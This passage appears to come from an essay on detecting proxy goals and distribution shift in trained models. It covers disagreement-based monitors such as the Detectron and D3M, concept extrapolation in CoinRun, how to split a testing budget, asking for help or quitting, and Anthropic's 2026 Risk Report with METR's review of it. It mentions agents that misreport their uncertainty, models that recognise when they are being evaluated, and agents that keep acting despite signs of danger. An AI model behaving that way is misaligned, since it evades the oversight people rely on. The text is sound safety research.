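The third step is needed because a flexible network can learn to disagree about almost any small batch by memorising it. The researchers also stop training a copy if its performance on held-out old data drops by more than 5 per cent.

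The copies have the same design and learning procedure as the original, so the test looks for rivals that this particular model can easily learn. Ginsberg and colleagues illustrate why this matters with a network trained on handwritten digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 or 80 degrees. The network was almost equally accurate at every angle tested from −5 to 85 degrees. A digit at 50 degrees is new, but it should be hard to train a copy that misclassifies it while still classifying the training digits correctly. Ben-David and colleagues' divergence, by contrast, does not require correct answers on the training data.

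The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that the test detected, at a false-alarm rate of 5 per cent. The last column shows results for a more direct measure of distance, a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones.

| Shift | 10 inputs | 20 inputs | 50 inputs | Old-or-new classifier, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newly collected photographs of the same kinds of object | 37 | 54 | 83 | 4 |
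| Tissue images from another hospital | 97 | 100 | 96 | 59 |
| Heart patients from other hospitals and countries | 24 | 57 | 82 | 98 |

The new photographs look very similar to the old ones, yet the model's accuracy fell from 87 to 77 per cent. The old-or-new classifier caught the change about as often as it would have raised a false alarm. Checking for disagreement caught it in 83 per cent of batches.

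The comparison is somewhat unfair to the distance-based method, because the old-or-new classifier has to use half of its batch for training and so has only 25 new inputs to learn from. On the heart patients it did better than the version of the Detectron in the table, although another version, which measures how spread out the copies' answers are, reached 100 per cent. On the photographs, ordinary copies that hadn't been trained to disagree still disagreed enough to catch 74 per cent of the batches of 50.

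The evidence is less encouraging for goals. In Czempin and colleagues' CoinRun experiments, asking for help when several models disagreed worked no better than asking at random. This is what one would expect if the models had all learned to go right, just as the two ordinary networks on Waterbirds both seem to have used the background. Copies trained to disagree, as in the Detectron, might do better. But a copy could also easily learn to act differently whenever the scenery is new, which would set off the alarm for a harmless change.

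To reduce false alarms of this kind, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, replace the trained copies with a network whose last layer is a probability distribution over many possible last layers. Their monitor, D3M, draws several of these layers, finds the one that disagrees most often with the network's average answer, and compares its rate of disagreement with the usual range on old data. Once the model is in use, D3M needs no further training and no access to the training data, which may contain private records.

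One test of D3M used hospital records and models that predict whether a patient will die within 14 days. A model trained on admissions before 2018 lost little or no accuracy in later years, and D3M raised few alarms. A model trained only on patients aged 18 to 52 became clearly worse as the share of patients of other ages grew, and D3M flagged the change about as well as the strongest alternatives.

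In batches of 50, D3M detected 74 per cent of the shifts in the photographs, 99 per cent in the tissue images and 69 per cent in the heart-patient data. The last figure is unreliable because its standard deviation over ten runs was 33 points. Nguyen and colleagues describe these rates as comparable to the Detectron's. However, the Detectron figures in their comparison match those that Ginsberg and colleagues measured with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, while D3M was allowed 10 per cent.

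D3M can also miss wrong goals because its possible last layers all receive the same features from the rest of the network. If the CoinRun agent's features don't represent the coin, as Trinh and colleagues concluded, no choice of last layer could produce a disagreement about where the coin is.

The same problem can affect models that share only their data. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), a review of ways to monitor models used for risk decisions, notes that comparing several models gives fewer false alarms than watching one, because harmless shifts tend to leave the models in agreement. But if the models all learned from the same biased data, they can make the same errors while their disagreement stays low.

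This is a particular concern for language models, since developers train many of them on much the same text. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (Gorbett, 2026) proposes a check that needs little compute, which records how improbable each word of one model's answer is according to a second model. It is meant to catch wrong answers that the first model gave confidently. Finding the words improbable would be a good reason to look at an answer, but finding them probable would be weaker evidence that the answer is sound if both models had learned, for example, to please the user.

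### Candidate goals from unlabelled levels

These methods compare answers to single inputs, but an agent's goal shows in a long series of actions. Armstrong and colleagues used a related method on a CoinRun agent, looking for rival rewards instead of rival answers.

After training on ordinary levels, the agent explored 50 levels with the coin moved. It moved mostly to the right, received no reward and stored the pictures from the first 50 time steps of each level. ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation) then compared these pictures with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

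A "prudent" agent pursued the average of the two candidate reward functions. Alternatively, the program could show a person two pictures, one that scored highly under each candidate, and ask which was right. The agent then trained for another 100,000 steps in the changed levels, using the chosen function as its reward.

After ordinary training, the agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of the changed levels. The prudent agent got it in 65.42 per cent, and the agent with the chosen reward got it in 71.70 per cent. In the recorded level where the ordinary agent jumps against the wall forever, the agent with the chosen reward turns back for the coin.

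One answer from a person therefore improved the score by more than 12 percentage points over ordinary training. The agent still missed the coin in over a quarter of the levels, and the score doesn't show whether this was because it lacked skill or because its goal was still partly wrong.

Averaging the candidate rewards works in CoinRun because an agent can satisfy both by going to the wall first and then back to the coin. If one candidate rewarded breaking a vase and the other rewarded leaving it intact, the average would give the agent no reason to do either.

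It is hard to tell how far the method would extend. ACE is proprietary and two of the paper's authors work for the company Aligned AI, so outsiders can't easily check how the program arrived at exactly the right two candidates. CoinRun has few objects that could plausibly be the goal, whereas a request to a language model may have dozens of plausible readings. The agent also had to explore the new levels before anyone knew which goal it was pursuing. That does no harm in a game, but it would be a serious drawback where a mistake can't be undone.

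### Dividing a test budget

Testers can use both unusual inputs and disagreements between models to decide where to look, but checking either takes time. Suppose a company has a large record of situations from trial use and can pay experts to check its model's behaviour in 100 of them. A detector has picked out one pool of inputs that look unusual, and a second pool contains inputs on which a set of candidate models, trained to disagree, gave different outputs.

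Suppose also that the model has two faults the company doesn't know about.

- One is a proxy goal that some of the candidate models don't share. It causes bad behaviour in 10 per cent of the inputs on which the candidates disagree and in none of the unusual ones, like a moved coin in familiar scenery.
- The other is a proxy goal that all the candidates share, so it never causes a disagreement. It shows in 3 per cent of the unusual inputs.

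If a fault appears in a fraction *p* of a large pool, the probability of finding it at least once in *k* random checks is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

| Checks on disagreements | Checks on unusual inputs | Finds the unshared goal | Finds the shared goal | Finds both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0% | 95% | 0% |
| 10 | 90 | 65% | 94% | 61% |
| 30 | 70 | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| 50 | 50 | 99% | 78% | 78% |
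| 100 | 0 | Almost 100% | 0% | 0% |

The best division is about 30 checks on disagreements and 70 on unusual inputs. Faults are more common among the disagreements, so after 30 checks there, more would add little to the chance of finding a first fault. The remaining checks are more useful on the unusual inputs, where faults are rarer.

The percentages are invented, and a real company would know neither of them. It could start with inputs on which the candidates disagree, then move on to unusual inputs once a few dozen checks had turned up nothing new. How many checks to keep for unusual inputs depends mainly on how likely the candidates are to all share a proxy goal, which is a serious possibility if one strong bias shaped them all. A third fault might show in neither pool, so a few checks on randomly chosen inputs would also make sense. None of the checks will help if the experts can't recognise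 bad behaviour, as with the engineer who misses a subtle flaw in a program.

### Asking for help and quitting

Checks before release can't cover every situation, so an agent will sometimes face a new one with nobody watching. Ordinary detectors were poor at identifying when the CoinRun agent should ask for help, but theoretical results describe what asking can achieve.

Most learning algorithms with guarantees work by trying every kind of behaviour and learning from the mistakes, which assumes that the agent can recover from any mistake. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2025) drops this assumption. In its model, an agent's payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these payoffs. Small risks add up quickly, so an agent that takes a 0.1 per cent risk in every round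 has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 rounds.

The agent keeps a running guess about a mentor's policy. It acts on that guess if it has already seen the mentor take the same action in a similar situation, and otherwise asks the mentor what to do. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that, as the number of rounds grows, both the agent's shortfall compared with the mentor and the share of rounds in which it asks approach zero.

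The proof assumes that the mentor is available and sets the standard of good behaviour. It also assumes that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in similar situations as what the mentor would choose there. Finally, the mentor's policy must belong to a class that an agent could learn by standard methods if there were no risk of catastrophe. Without this last condition, any algorithm provably either keeps asking the mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

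This guarantee does not require anyone to list rival goals, but it depends on a suitable measure of similarity. By pixel count, a CoinRun screen with a coin behind the character is nearly identical to one with only empty ground there. An agent using that measure that had seen the mentor run right on the empty screen would also run right on the screen with the coin, without asking the mentor. To prevent this, the measure would have to give great weight to a few yellow pixels, and whoever chose it would need to know that coins matter.

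*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2026) gives an algorithm for an agent that can fall back on a safe action when no mentor is available. The algorithm's performance becomes optimal in the limit, though under stronger assumptions.

One objection is that an agent with the wrong goal would have no reason to ask. Plaut agrees that a misaligned agent would probably misreport its uncertainty. He proposes asking as part of training, when an agent that is unsure of its objective has a reason to find out more, not as a way to catch a misaligned agent later. This seems a fair answer for an agent that is still unsure, but it doesn't help with one like the CoinRun agent, which was on average about as confident in its actions in the changed levels as in the ordinary ones.

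In the CoinRun experiments, the researchers could train an expert on the changed levels to serve as the mentor, but it is less clear who the mentor would be for agents built on language models. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri et al., 2025) tested quitting instead. It found that language-model agents tend to keep acting even when there are signs of danger. When the prompt also told the agent that it could quit, and should do so if it couldn't rule out negative consequences, safety ratings rose by 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 3 and helpfulness ratings fell by only 0.03.

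A few lines of text produced this large benefit, and they required no knowledge of what might go wrong. But the agent has to recognise that an action might have bad consequences, so the result mostly applies to agents that understand the risk and carry on out of habit. An agent that had learned a proxy goal might see nothing wrong with its plan.

An agent could also stop when its own confidence is low. Plaut, Khanh and Trinh (2025) examined the probabilities that language models assign to their answers to multiple-choice questions. After pretraining, the probabilities matched how often the answers were right. After post-training, they no longer matched, but answers with higher probabilities were still more likely to be correct. A developer could therefore set a confidence threshold by experiment, at least for questions with known answers. On questions about what the designers want, however,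 a model can be confidently wrong for the same reason as the CoinRun agent.

### What one company's assurance rests on

Developers already have to argue that their models are safe without knowing every goal the models might be pursuing. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* makes this kind of argument about the risk that a misaligned model causes a catastrophe. It treats known and unknown misalignment separately, and divides the unknown kind into pervasive misalignment and context-dependent misalignment, which appears only in some situations.

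Anthropic considers severe pervasive misalignment very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, based on its experience with earlier models, its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial, the particular training processes behind the current models, and its alignment assessment. An agent that behaves well until the coin moves would belong in the context-dependent category, for which Anthropic instead claims that the expected harm is low. It acknowledges that such misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects, and that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes.

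In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this part of the report for METR, a research group that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were still limited and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

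Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions during the publication process.

Anthropic's main reason for accepting the conclusion is that the models aren't able to cause a catastrophe, which makes them safe in this respect whether training gave them the intended goal or a proxy. This reason weakens as models become more capable, and Anthropic's own list of limitations includes the possibility that capabilities and tendencies change suddenly with scale.
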